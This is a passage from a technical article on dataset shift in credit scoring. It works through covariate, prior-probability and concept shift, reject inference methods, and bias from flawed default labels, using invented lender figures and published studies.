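The weight is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.714 for band A and 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.667 for band B. Among 100,000 past borrowers, the 3,500 failures in band A count as 2,500 and the 4,500 in band B count as 7,500. The weighted total is 10,000 failures, a rate of 10%.

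The same method works for any average. Let E(x,y) be the model's error on a case. Its average error in use is:

Σ p_use(x) p(y|x) E(x,y) = Σ p_train(x) p(y|x) w(x) E(x,y)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so the lender can estimate it from past borrowers. Lemberger and Panico (2020) derive this and give its conditions in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. The relation p(y|x) must be the same in training and use, and p_train(x) must be above zero wherever p_use(x) is. If the lender had never lent to anyone in band B, no weight could make up for the missing outcomes.

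A builder can apply the weights when fitting a model or when testing it. Weighted testing, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe as importance-weighted cross-validation, is less controversial. Storkey makes a good argument in his chapter that weights are unnecessary in fitting. A model such as logistic regression estimates p(y|x) directly. If it has the correct form, a change in p(x) does not alter the quantity it estimates, and the old fit remains right. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, follows Storkey in calling covariate shift "rather benign".

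Hand reaches a similar conclusion about samples whose distortion depends on their features, but says it holds only if the features include everything that predicts the outcome and the model can represent the true relation. He cautions that it is risky to assert both conditions with confidence.

If the features are incomplete, p(y|x) may change along with the applicants. Band B may once have consisted mainly of established freelancers, whereas the advertising brings in people who have just left a salaried job. If the lender records only the band, it will see a larger band B with a higher failure rate. Weights based on the band can't correct this, because the problem is no longer covariate shift.

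If the model has the wrong form, weighting can help. Suppose that another lender sorts applicants into three groups by how irregular their income is, with levels 0, 1 and 2, and fits a straight line to their failure rates by least squares. The true rates do not lie on a straight line:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| Share in training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
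| Share in use | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Prediction without weights | 3.2% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Prediction with weights | 1.0% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

The unweighted line fits level 0 well because most past borrowers were at that level. In the new mix, it predicts an average failure rate of 11.0%, when the true rate is 12.6%. The weighted line predicts the average correctly and is closer for level 2, which now has half the applicants, but it badly understates the risk at level 0. A lender that prices loans individually might not want that trade-off. It would do better to estimate a separate rate for each level, which would give correct predictions in both mixes without any weights.

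Theoretical results support both sides of this argument. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) discusses Shimodaira's 2000 work on maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If no version of the model is correct, unweighted maximum likelihood finds the best approximation for the training population, which can be very different from the best one for the population in use. If some version is correct, unweighted maximum likelihood finds it despite the shift.

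*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of correctly specified problems, no method improves on the worst-case error of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. It also proves that weighted likelihood is optimal in this sense for certain worst cases where the model is misspecified.

A large, flexible model may still need importance weights. Most of the studies that found weights unnecessary for such models assumed that the model could represent the true function, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* points out that flexible models can be misspecified too.

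Weights also make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. A rough measure of precision is the effective sample size, which is the number of cases divided by the average squared weight. For the two-band lender, 10,000 past loans are equivalent to about 8,400 equally weighted ones. For the three-level lender, they are equivalent to only about 3,500, because a tenth of the borrowers have a weight of 5. Because of this loss of precision, Lemberger and Panico's bound on the error in use grows with the variance of the weights.

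In an experiment on 699 breast tumors, researchers deliberately distorted the training sample and then tried to correct the distortion by weighting the training examples. The weights helped most with the simplest classifiers and sometimes made the results slightly worse with moderately complex ones. This roughly fits the idea that weighting mainly compensates for a model that is too simple, although the weights also helped a little with the most complex classifiers.

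### An early test of weighting on loans

With two bands, the lender can calculate the weights by counting. With dozens of features, estimating p_use(x) and p_train(x) separately and dividing the first by the second is risky, because a small error in the denominator can greatly change the ratio. The lender can instead train a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones. If the classifier gives an old applicant a probability c of being new, that applicant's importance weight is proportional to c / (1 − c).

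Qian and colleagues tried a version of this, called *adversarial validation*, on LendingClub data. They trained credit models on 247,276 loans from January 2018 to June 2019 and tested them on 29,409 loans from July 2019 to September 2020. Their classifier distinguished old loans from new ones with an AUROC of 0.968, so the two groups were very different. They then used its output in three ways:

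| Method | AUROC on later loans |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7237 |
| Weight each old loan by its probability of being new | 0.7202 |
| Keep only the old loans most like the new ones (best result) | 0.7315 |
| Train on all loans, but tune on those most like the new ones (best result) | 0.7327 |

Weighting therefore made the ranking slightly worse. However, this was not quite a test of importance weighting, because Qian and colleagues used c instead of c / (1 − c), which shrinks the largest weights. The two better results are also overstated, because each is the highest of 20 attempts on the same test loans. Even so, the gain is under one percentage point.

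A bigger problem is that Qian and colleagues kept only loans that borrowers had repaid or LendingClub had written off, which left 276,685 of 1,160,066. The loans ran for 36 or 60 months, but the dataset covered only 33 months, so almost all the repaid ones must have been paid off early. Loans issued later had to end sooner after they were issued to be included. The classifier may therefore have detected differences in which loans had finished as well as changes in who was borrowing.

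### Prior probability shift and the change in odds

Lenders often create prior probability shift on purpose. Kelly's sample of loans, for example, kept only some of the customers who had paid well. Suppose the invented lender trains a model on all 8,000 failures among 100,000 past borrowers and a random 8,000 of the 92,000 good payers. Half of these borrowers failed, and the model predicts a failure rate of 37.7% for band A and 67.0% for band B. These rates are far too high, but the lender can correct them without retraining.

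The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which splits the odds of failure into two parts:

p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = [ p(y=1) / p(y=0) ] × [ p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0) ]

The first part is the *prior odds*, the odds of failure before the lender knows anything about the borrower. The other part depends only on p(x|y). Random sampling within each class leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so only the prior odds need correcting:

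new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the training sample, the prior odds are 1 to 1. In reality they are 8 to 92, so the lender multiplies the odds in each band by 8/92. For band A, odds of 0.605 become 0.0526, which is a probability of 5%. For band B, odds of 2.03 become 0.176, or 15%.

The same formula applies when the failure rate changes in the real world, as long as p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose that the rate doubles from 8% to 16%. The prior odds then rise by a factor of (0.16 / 0.84) / (0.08 / 0.92) = 2.19, and the new rates are:

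Band A: 0.0526 × 2.19 = 0.115, or a probability of 10.3%

Band B: 0.1765 × 2.19 = 0.387, or a probability of 27.9%

In a logistic regression, the lender only has to add log 2.19 = 0.78 to the constant b₀, because the model is in terms of log odds. Doubling the predicted probabilities would give 10% and 30%, and turn a prediction of 60% into an impossible 120%. Tasche notes that the odds formula is popular in credit risk because it avoids this problem.

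If p(x|y) stays the same, the new failure rate also determines the new mix of applicants. Band B makes up a larger share of failed borrowers than of good payers, so if the failure rate doubles, band B has to grow from 30% to 32.3% of applicants. If half of the applicants are in band B instead, the corrected rates average 19.1%, not 16%, and either p(x|y) has changed or the estimate of 16% is wrong.

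Tasche shows the same problem on a 17-grade rating scale. In his constructed example, 1% of past borrowers defaulted and a bank expects 5% of current ones to default. The current borrowers' grades have a distribution that prior probability shift could not produce. The odds formula gave an average default probability of 6%. Seven other methods matched or nearly matched the 5% target, but their default probabilities for individual grades still differed.

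Such disagreements affect how much capital a bank must hold, because the regulatory formula applies a curved function to each borrower's default probability rather than to the average. Tasche used the square root as a simple stand-in for this function, and its average ranged from 0.132 to 0.192 depending on the method. He prefers methods that match the expected default rate and keep the AUROC at its training value. This is reasonable for a cautious bank, but a stable AUROC is also an assumption that nobody can check until the outcomes are known.

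Often the lender doesn't know the new failure rate either. Lemberger and Panico explain how to estimate it from new applicants without any outcomes. The method starts with the old rate, uses it to correct each applicant's predicted probability of failure, takes the average as the new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. In their test on three medical datasets, one class made up half the training cases but only 20% of the test cases. The method estimated the test share at between 18.0% and 24.8%. On the diabetes data, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with about 78% using the true share.

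The researchers had created those test sets by sampling within each class, so prior probability shift held by construction. In lending, the same method can go badly wrong. Suppose that the invented lender's advertising has raised band B's share to 50% and the true failure rate is now 10%. A lender that assumes prior probability shift has to explain the growth of band B by a rise in failures. Band B makes up 56.25% of failures and 27.7% of good payers, so a share of 50% implies a failure rate of about 78%:

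(0.50 − 0.277) / (0.5625 − 0.277) = 0.78

Any lender would notice that this is absurd, but a smaller covariate shift could produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. For example, if advertising increased band B to 32.3%, the method would give an estimate that the failure rate had doubled to 16%, when it had risen only to 8.2%.

### Concept shift and new labels

Concept shift in lending means that borrowers with the same recorded features now carry a different risk. A recession may hurt freelancers more than salaried employees, for example. Qian and colleagues mention changes in loan policy, since a change in the interest rate may make the same borrower riskier.

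In the table of explanations for an 11% failure rate, concept shift raised the rate in band B from 15% to 25% and left band A at 5%. If the lender wrongly treated this as prior probability shift, it would predict 7.0% for band A and 20.1% for band B. The average prediction would be 10.9%, so the lender would see almost nothing wrong if it checked only the overall rate. It would charge band A too much and band B too little.

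No calculation from the features can correct this, because p(x) has not changed. The lender needs new labels to refit the model. It may not need many for a single band. Among 400 new band B loans, a failure rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, small enough to rule out the old rate of 15%. A model with many features needs far more labels, because the relation between features and failure may have changed for some borrowers and not for others.

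The lender also has to decide how much old data to keep. Recent loans reflect the present relation better, but using only those makes the estimates noisier. Old loans did little harm in the dataset that Qian and colleagues studied. When they varied the first month of their training data, the best AUROC was 0.7256, using loans from February 2018 onwards, and using all the data gave 0.7237. Performance began to fall clearly only when they dropped everything before about February 2019.

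Collecting labels takes time, and Hand's bank could not safely shorten the wait by using only the outcomes it already knew. A sample that included early defaulters but left out customers who were still paying would make lending look too risky. Hand mentions survival analysis as a way round this. Survival models estimate when borrowers default, so they can use data from a loan that has gone ten months without default, without treating it as repaid.

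Before fully retraining its models, a lender can check how much it would gain. Shoeibi and colleagues did this with their LendingClub models, whose predicted probabilities were off by seven to eight percentage points on 2016 loans. They trained new models on 234,445 loans from 2016 and compared them with the 2013 models on 58,612 other 2016 loans. The new models' AUROC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, so retraining would have done little to improve how the models ranked loans by risk.

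A much simpler correction reduced the calibration error by 64% to 93%, depending on the model. Shoeibi and colleagues added one constant to the log odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. Like the formula for prior probability shift, this multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but the factor is calculated by matching the average rather than from the change in prior odds.

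The success of this correction does not prove that prior probability shift occurred, because a constant factor can get the average right and still misprice each band, as the lender with 7.0% and 20.1% shows. The correction also used default rates that a lender would not have known when it granted the loans. But if a single constant does nearly as well as retraining on recent outcomes, a lender can probably postpone retraining, which costs more.

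### Which kind of shift credit data show

Hand's study of British personal loans is one of the clearest demonstrations that credit models deteriorate, but it is hard to say which shift was responsible. The dataset had 17 features, and 8.86% of the customers were bad. Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple model that separates the classes with a weighted sum of the features, with a classification tree, which is more complicated. He trained both on the odd-numbered customers among the first 5,000 and tested them on even-numbered customers up to the 60,000th, weighting errors to balance the rare bad customers against the common good ones.

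Hand argues that the tree's lead fades because the linear model captures the broad differences between good and bad customers, which tend to last, while the tree also captures finer details, which are more likely to disappear. His conclusion that builders should not over-refine a model is sensible, but the evidence for the tree's initial lead is weak, because at the average bad rate its 2,500 training customers would have included only about 220 bad ones.

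Covariate shift alone could explain Hand's main finding, that a fixed rule made more errors over time. If all errors count equally, the invented lender's best rule is to classify everyone as a good payer, because most people in both bands repay. When band B grows to half of applicants, that rule's error rate rises from 8% to 10%, although it is still the best rule. The tree's shrinking lead might also come from covariate shift, if the kinds of customer it classified better became less common. To identify concept shift, Hand would have had to compare the default rates of similar customers at different times.

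In *A Novel Dynamic Ensemble Learning (DEL) Framework to Combat The Dataset Shift*, Zhang, Andreeva and Dong (2025) concluded that covariate shift was more important than concept shift in their data on *loss given default*, the share of a debt that creditors lose after a default. They used 3,058 defaulted debts of 715 American companies and compared the distribution of each variable in 1987–2009 with its distribution in 2010–2020. All 12 features had changed significantly, most of all the federal interest rate, but the distribution of losses had not (p = 0.083).

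This does not follow, because they tested p(x) and p(y) but not p(y|x). Stable losses alongside changing features could be a sign of concept shift. If the invented lender's band B grew to 50% but the lender's overall failure rate stayed at 8%, the rates within the bands must have changed, perhaps to 4% and 12%. Covariate shift can leave the overall rate unchanged only if the features that changed have little effect on the outcome or their effects cancel out. That may have happened with the corporate debts, but the published tests can't distinguish it from a change in p(y|x).

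The study is more convincing about how models behave when new cases fall outside the range of the training data. Loss given default lies between 0 and 1 by definition. On the later debts, a linear regression predicted losses of up to 2.6 times the debt, and a neural network up to 4.6 times. A random forest, which averages outcomes from the training data, never predicted more than 0.81 times the debt.

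Zhang and colleagues therefore trained many models on different subsets of the features. For each new debt, they ignored any model that used a feature whose value fell outside its training range. In tests that used earlier debts to predict later ones, this reduced the mean squared error of linear regression from 0.158 to 0.143, and that of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, from 0.122 to 0.112. Some of the improvement came from averaging many models, which gave errors of 0.145 and 0.118 without the range check.

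## How to handle rejected applicants, who have no repayment record

So far the invented lender has accepted every applicant. Real lenders reject many people, who then have no loan to repay or default on. The lender may keep their applications, but it has no labels for them. It therefore trains and tests its model only on applicants whom an earlier model or a loan officer approved. If those approvals were better than chance, these people default less often than applicants in general would.

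*Sample selection bias* arises when the training data leave out cases in a way that depends on their outcome. Methods for learning about rejected applicants are called *reject inference*. As before, we assume that the default label itself is correct.

### Storkey's selection variable

Storkey's chapter on dataset shift describes selection with a variable v, which is 1 for cases that enter the training data and 0 for the rest. Here, v = 1 means that the lender accepted the applicant. The training data come from p(x,y|v=1), but the model has to score everyone who applies. By Bayes' rule, the default rate among accepted applicants with features x is:

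p(y=1|x,v=1) = p(y=1|x) × P(v=1|x,y=1) / P(v=1|x)

The last two terms compare how often the lender accepts future defaulters with how often it accepts all applicants with the same features. If acceptance depends only on the recorded features, the two rates are equal and p(y|x) is the same for accepted applicants as for all applicants. Only the mix of features differs, so this is covariate shift. If acceptance also depends on the outcome, p(y|x) differs too.

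Suppose the invented lender accepts 12,000 of its 30,000 band B applicants. It could choose them at random. Or a loan officer could interview them and notice things that the lender doesn't record, such as a business about to lose its main client. Say the officer accepts 20% of the future defaulters and 43.5% of the good payers:

| Failure rate in band B | All 30,000 applicants | 12,000 accepted | 18,000 refused |
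|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Officer's choice | 15% | 7.5% | 20% |

A model trained on the applicants the officer accepted will predict a 7.5% failure rate for band B. The lender can't find the mistake in its own records, because they would look the same if band B's true failure rate were 7.5% and the lender had chosen applicants at random.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses two terms from statistics to describe rejected applicants' missing labels. Labels are *missing at random* if, given the recorded features, acceptance doesn't depend on the outcome, and *missing not at random* if it does. Labels can be missing not at random when staff overrule the score because of something the model leaves out, such as a court judgment for debt, or when privacy rules remove a feature that an older model used. They are closer to missing at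 random when a lender automates its decisions and documents every change.

### Ignoring the rejects, or weighting the accepted

Leaving rejected applicants out of the training data costs the lender no money, and it is defensible if the lender chose at random within each band. The shift is then covariate shift, which leaves the model's prediction for each band correct. But the overall failure rate among borrowers can still understate the rate among applicants. If the lender accepted 90% of band A and 40% of band B, 6.6% of its borrowers fail to repay, whereas 8% of all applicants would have failed.

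Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each borrower's weight by their chance of acceptance. A band A borrower then counts as 1.11 applicants and a band B borrower as 2.5, which brings the estimate back to 8%. When the officer chooses whom to accept, the same weights give 5.75%, because the accepted band B borrowers are unusually safe and each still counts as 2.5 applicants.

Weighting can greatly reduce precision when a lender accepts very few applicants of some kind. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them, including 63.4% of those from existing customers but only 6.5% of those from new ones. After weighting, one borrower represented 307 applicants, and the effective sample size was only 342. Leaving out the new customers raised it to about 1,950, but they were the people the bank knew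 least about. Weighting cannot help with the 66% of refused applications at LendingClub that had credit scores below 662, the lowest score on any loan it funded in 2014.

The features recorded for accepted and rejected applicants may not match either. LendingClub's public files have 151 features for accepted applicants and nine for rejected ones, according to *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025). *Hidden Tails* (2026) notes that even shared features differ. For example, the loan amount for an accepted applicant may include a reduction by the credit department, whereas for a rejected applicant it is the amount requested. A model of acceptance could learn these recording differences and produce misleading weights.

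### Heckman's correction

In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed a method for selection that depends on the outcome. It uses two equations:

Acceptance: a = z·γ + u, and the lender accepts the applicant if a > 0

Outcome: r = x·β + e

Here z and x are recorded features, γ and β are their weights, and u and e are everything the features don't explain. If r measures losses and the loan officer has useful private information, u and e are negatively correlated: people who impress the officer more than their records would suggest tend to cause smaller losses. Let ρ be this correlation and σ the standard deviation of e. If u and e follow a joint normal distribution and u has variance 1, the average outcome among accepted applicants is:

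E[r | x, z, accepted] = x·β + ρσ × φ(z·γ) / Φ(z·γ)

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio φ/Φ is largest for borrowers whom the lender would usually refuse, since the officer must have seen something good in them. The builder first fits the acceptance equation to all applicants, then calculates the ratio for each borrower and adds it to the outcome model as an extra feature. To predict for applicants in general, the builder uses x·β alone. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, a variant called the bivariate probit fits both equations together.

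The method works best if z includes a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment, such as the strictness of the officer who happened to handle the application. Without one, the ratio depends on the same features as the rest of the model, and the result relies heavily on the normality assumption.

Other methods need a *shadow variable*, which predicts repayment but doesn't affect acceptance once the outcome and the other features are known. Bücker proves that a lender's own scorecard usually rules out such a variable. If the scorecard predicts default as well as it can, any feature that improves its predictions also affects whom the lender accepts. An exception is a feature whose effect the scorecard can't represent, such as one with a U-shaped effect when the scorecard is linear.

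Without a good shadow variable, estimates can be very imprecise, as happened with the German bank's data. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. It estimated that a good payer's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a defaulter with the same features. But months at the address hardly predicted default (p = 0.57), and Bücker's rough 95% range for that estimate now runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

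A lender can instead calculate how much its conclusions depend on the unknown selection. Without any assumption, band B's failure rate after the officer's choice could be anywhere from 3%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 63%, if none would have. Now let k be how many times likelier the lender is to accept a good payer than a future defaulter with the same features. It follows from Bayes' rule that:

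odds of default among all applicants = odds among accepted applicants × k

For band B, k = 1 gives 7.5%, k = 1.65 gives 11.8%, and the true value of 2.18 gives 15%. Bücker allowed k to reach 1.65 for the German bank's existing customers. After he allowed for sampling error, only one of the nine coefficients that were statistically significant in the ordinary model still had a clear sign, the one for the lowest credit bureau class.

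### Guessing the missing labels

Another approach labels the rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. The crudest version labels them all as defaults. *Extrapolation* labels them with a model trained on accepted applicants, so the new model can learn little from these labels beyond the old model's predictions. *Parcelling* sorts applicants into bands by predicted risk. In each band, it multiplies the default rate among accepted applicants by a chosen factor, then randomly labels rejects as defaults at the resulting rate. The right factor for band B would be 20 / 7.5 = 2.67, but the lender cannot learn this from its own data.

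Self-learning labels only those rejects about whom a model is confident, then retrains the model and repeats the process. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that this is risky because a model trained on accepted applicants can be confidently wrong about people unlike them, and each round builds on earlier mistakes. Their version, *bias-aware self-learning*, tries to limit the damage:

1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares each reject with the accepted applicants. The method drops the least similar rejects, whose labels would be unreliable, and the most similar, who would add little information.
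2. A logistic regression scores a random sample of the remaining rejects. The safest become "good" and the riskiest "bad", with more bads than goods because rejects should default more often. Those in between stay unlabeled.
3. A more powerful model, based on decision trees, trains on the accepted applicants and the newly labeled rejects. This is the model that will score new applicants.
4. The last two steps repeat until the new model stops improving or no confident cases remain.

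To judge improvement in the last step, they test the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. This *Bayesian evaluation* uses the real labels of accepted applicants and draws a random label for each reject from a prior probability, usually the lender's existing score. A reject with a score of 60% is therefore labeled a default in about six draws out of ten. The procedure calculates AUROC or any other measure for each set of labels and repeats the draws until the average result settles.

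But the existing score may be too optimistic about rejected applicants. If the invented lender gave its rejected band B applicants a prior of 7.5%, the evaluation would support the lender's mistaken estimate for that band.

### The test on micro-loans

Kozodoi and colleagues had repayment outcomes for unselected applicants, which most studies of reject inference lack. Monedo, an online lender where three of the researchers had worked, made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. It granted 1,967 of them without scoring the applicants. The researchers also had 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved after scoring and 18,047 refused applications, with 2,409 features for each. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months.

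Of the borrowers Monedo had selected, 39% were bad, compared with 66% in the unselected sample. Selection can't explain this gap if the dataset includes all the rejects and the unselected borrowers match the full applicant pool, because a 66% bad rate would require about 22,600 bad applicants among only 18,047 rejects. Many refused applications are probably missing, since Monedo historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants, but a difference in when the loans were made could also contribute to the gap.

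The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the unselected borrowers. The last column is the average bad rate if the lender accepts the safest 20% to 40% according to the model:

| Training method | AUROC | Bad rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejects as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
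| Weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most methods did little better than ignoring the rejects, and some did much worse. Bias-aware self-learning was best on every measure, but it reduced the bad rate by less than two percentage points. In simulations, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selection. The best models in those simulations used labels for only about 3% to 9% of rejects, because the harm from wrong labels outweighed the benefit of extra cases. Heckman's method performed best in the simulations only when people overruled more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

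Better evaluation made a larger difference. Testing a model only on accepted applicants gave an AUROC estimate that was typically off by 0.123. Bayesian evaluation reduced this error to 0.011, while weighting did not reduce it (0.128). Bayesian evaluation also reduced the typical error in the bad rate among those accepted from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The existing scores were probably a good prior because Monedo's approval process was fully automated. In simulations where people overruled the scores, Bayesian evaluation was less accurate but still better than ignoring the rejects.

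Kozodoi and colleagues then estimated profits, assuming an average loan of $375 and average interest of 17.33%. The largest gain from bias-aware self-learning was 2.07 cents per dollar lent, assuming the lender loses everything on a default. Bayesian evaluation added up to 5.67 cents by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept. They also report gains per loan of $2.97 from self-learning and $29.27 from Bayesian evaluation if the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. The $29.27 figure is doubtful because it is 7.8% of the average loan, which exceeds their own maximum of 5.67%, or about $21.

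### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work gives little reason to expect more from guessed labels. Ribeiro and Raimundo tested a similar method, which labels only rejects who resemble accepted applicants, on data from LendingClub and the lender Home Credit. They found that reject inference generally involved a trade-off between AUROC and *kickout*, a measure that rises when a model turns away known defaulters whom the old model would have accepted. Their method did best on kickout and was competitive on AUROC in most experiments. But they had no outcomes for rejects, so a high kickout doesn't show that the people accepted in the defaulters' place would have repaid.

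Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* that accuracy fell slightly when models were repeatedly retrained on selected borrowers. Bücker reports that in 2026 they found that reject inference can raise accuracy during such retraining while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds, falls sharply. Accuracy can hide this drop because a model can score well by classifying nearly everyone as a good payer.

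Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference works. A conference abstract, *Reject Inference* (2025), reports that one side attributes any benefit to pure chance while the other expects moderate gains. The Monedo results support moderate gains, and they are more convincing than results from accepted applicants alone because the test sample was unselected. But they come from a micro-lender with a 66% bad rate, so they may not apply to a bank whose customers mostly repay.

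### Accepting some applicants at random

The most expensive remedy is to lend to a random sample of people whom the lender would normally refuse. Suppose that the invented lender accepts 400 of the 18,000 band B applicants its officer turned down. About 80 of them will fail to repay, which gives an estimate of 20% with a standard error of two percentage points. The lender can then combine this with the 7.5% among those the officer accepted:

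0.40 × 7.5% + 0.60 × 20% = 15%

If each failure costs €2,500 and each good loan earns €500, the lender loses €200,000 and earns €160,000, so the experiment costs €40,000. The cost depends heavily on who applies. Loans to about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 unselected borrowers went bad, which presumably hurt many of those borrowers as well as the lender.

A lender can spend less by experimenting only with borderline applicants. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates two versions of this approach for loans. In the first, every applicant between a clear acceptance threshold and a clear rejection threshold has the same chance of a loan. The second considers only applicants for whom the confidence interval around the predicted probability of repayment includes the decision threshold. Both avoid lending to the people most likely to default, but they provide no outcomes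 for applicants who are clearly rejected. To get a representative sample, a lender has to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance and record that chance so it can weight the results.

Even then, the new loans have the same kind of label as the old ones. Monedo's unselected sample showed how often applicants fell three months behind, which may differ from how often they never repaid. If the invented lender goes back to its usual label, with the same error rates for band B as before, it will record 64 of the 80 real failures among the 400 new borrowers as defaults, along with 32 of the 320 good payers. Its recorded default rate will be 24%, when the true rate is 20%. Accepting 4,000 people instead of 400 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

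## Why a representative sample can still have the wrong labels

The 400 randomly accepted band B borrowers have a recorded default rate of 24%, but only 20% will fail to repay. The difference comes from the label, not from selection, and a similar error would remain if the lender had accepted everyone.

Suppose again that the lender accepts everyone and its label is "90 days in arrears within 12 months". The true failure rates are 5% in band A and 15% in band B, but the recorded default rates are 3.95% and 20.5%.

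### The argument in four steps

The argument that dataset shift does not cover a flawed label runs as follows:

1. To look for dataset shift, a lender compares p(x,y) in training with p(x,y) in use. The comparison makes sense only if y is the same variable in both.
2. The variable that the lender has in both places is the recorded label, Y.
3. If the applicants, their repayment behavior and the labeling rules all stay the same, P(X,Y) stays the same. So do p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y), which rules out covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift.
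4. The target quantity, Y*, appears nowhere in the comparison. P(Y|X) and P(Y*|X) can therefore differ by any amount without causing a shift.

The invented lender's figures show this:

| Share of all applicants | Recorded in training | Recorded in use | Actual outcome, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band A, default | 2.765% | 2.765% | 3.5% |
| Band A, no default | 67.235% | 67.235% | 66.5% |
| Band B, default | 6.15% | 6.15% | 4.5% |
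| Band B, no default | 23.85% | 23.85% | 25.5% |

A test for dataset shift compares the first two columns of figures, which are identical. The measurement-induced bias is the difference between those two columns and the last one.

Labels in a representative sample can be wrong by any amount. A label that marked every good payer as a default and missed every failure to repay would give band B a default rate of 85% in both training and use. Real default labels are much more accurate, but the lender has to establish this from other evidence.

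### What the usual remedies leave in place

More data make the estimate more precise but do not reduce its bias. With 400 band B borrowers, the 95% confidence interval for the recorded default rate runs from about 16.5% to 24.5%. With 40,000, it runs from 20.1% to 20.9%, but the estimate is still 5.5 percentage points too high.

Random sampling gives every applicant the same chance of entering the data, but it does not correct their labels. A seasonal worker who falls three months behind over the winter is still labeled as a default before catching up.

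Importance weights change how much each band counts, but not the recorded default rate within a band. If band B grows to half of applicants, the correct weights give an overall recorded default rate of 12.2%, although only 10% will fail to repay. The gap between the two rates grows from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points because the weights give more influence to the band with the larger error. Weights that also depended on the label could turn band B's recorded rate of 20.5% into the true 15%, but the lender would need to know the true rate to calculate them.

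A held-out test uses the same label as the training data, so it can favor the wrong model. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and a lower score is better. Here are the scores for a model trained on the recorded label and for one that somehow predicts the true failure rates:

| Model's predictions for bands A and B | Brier score on recorded labels | Brier score on actual failures |
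|---|---|---|
| 3.95% and 20.5% | 0.0755 | 0.0725 |
| 5% and 15% | 0.0764 | 0.0715 |

The model with the true rates does worse than the other model by about 0.001 on the recorded labels, but better by the same margin on actual failures. A lender that chose between the two models using a held-out sample with recorded labels would reject the better one, and a larger sample would make this mistake more likely.

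In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) divide model development into two steps. A *measurement model* uses the available data to construct a stand-in for the target, and a *prediction model* learns to predict that stand-in from the features. Held-out data can test only the prediction model. A builder who trains directly on a recorded label is still using a measurement model, which assumes that the recorded label Y equals the target Y*. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that rely on this assumption.

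### Different risks that produce the same records

The lender might hope to work out the true failure rates from its records, but the records don't contain enough information. For each band, it observes one number, the recorded default rate. That number depends on three unknowns: the true failure rate, the share of failures that the label catches and the share of good payers that it wrongly marks. Many combinations give the same result:

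| | Invented lender | Perfect label | Equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band A: true failure rate | 5% | 3.95% | 10% |
| Band A: failures caught | 60% | 100% | 35% |
| Band A: good payers wrongly marked | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Band B: true failure rate | 15% | 20.5% | 10% |
| Band B: failures caught | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Band B: good payers wrongly marked | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Recorded default rate, band A | 3.95% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
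| Recorded default rate, band B | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

In the last column, the two bands are equally risky, and the whole difference between their recorded rates comes from the label. Since all three columns imply the same P(X,Y), no algorithm or statistical test can tell them apart using the features and recorded labels alone. In statistical terms, the true failure rate is *not identified* by these data.

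*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) gives a general version of this result. If two hypotheses produce the same observations and no single action is best under both, every learning method does worse than the best action under at least one of them. Suppose the lender has to predict one failure rate for band B without knowing whether the "perfect label" or the "equal risk" column is true. A prediction of 15.25% will be off by 5.25 percentage points in either case, and any other prediction would increase the larger of the two possible errors, no matter how many past loans the lender has.

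Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, discusses a related puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before that date. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations support two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Corfield argues that people choose between such predictions using background knowledge, for example about minerals.

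The lender also needs background knowledge, perhaps about how often people with irregular incomes catch up on payments. Observing one new emerald after Goodman's date would answer his question, but the lender could not determine which column is true even from a million new loans with the same kind of label.

### Hand's separation of samples from labels

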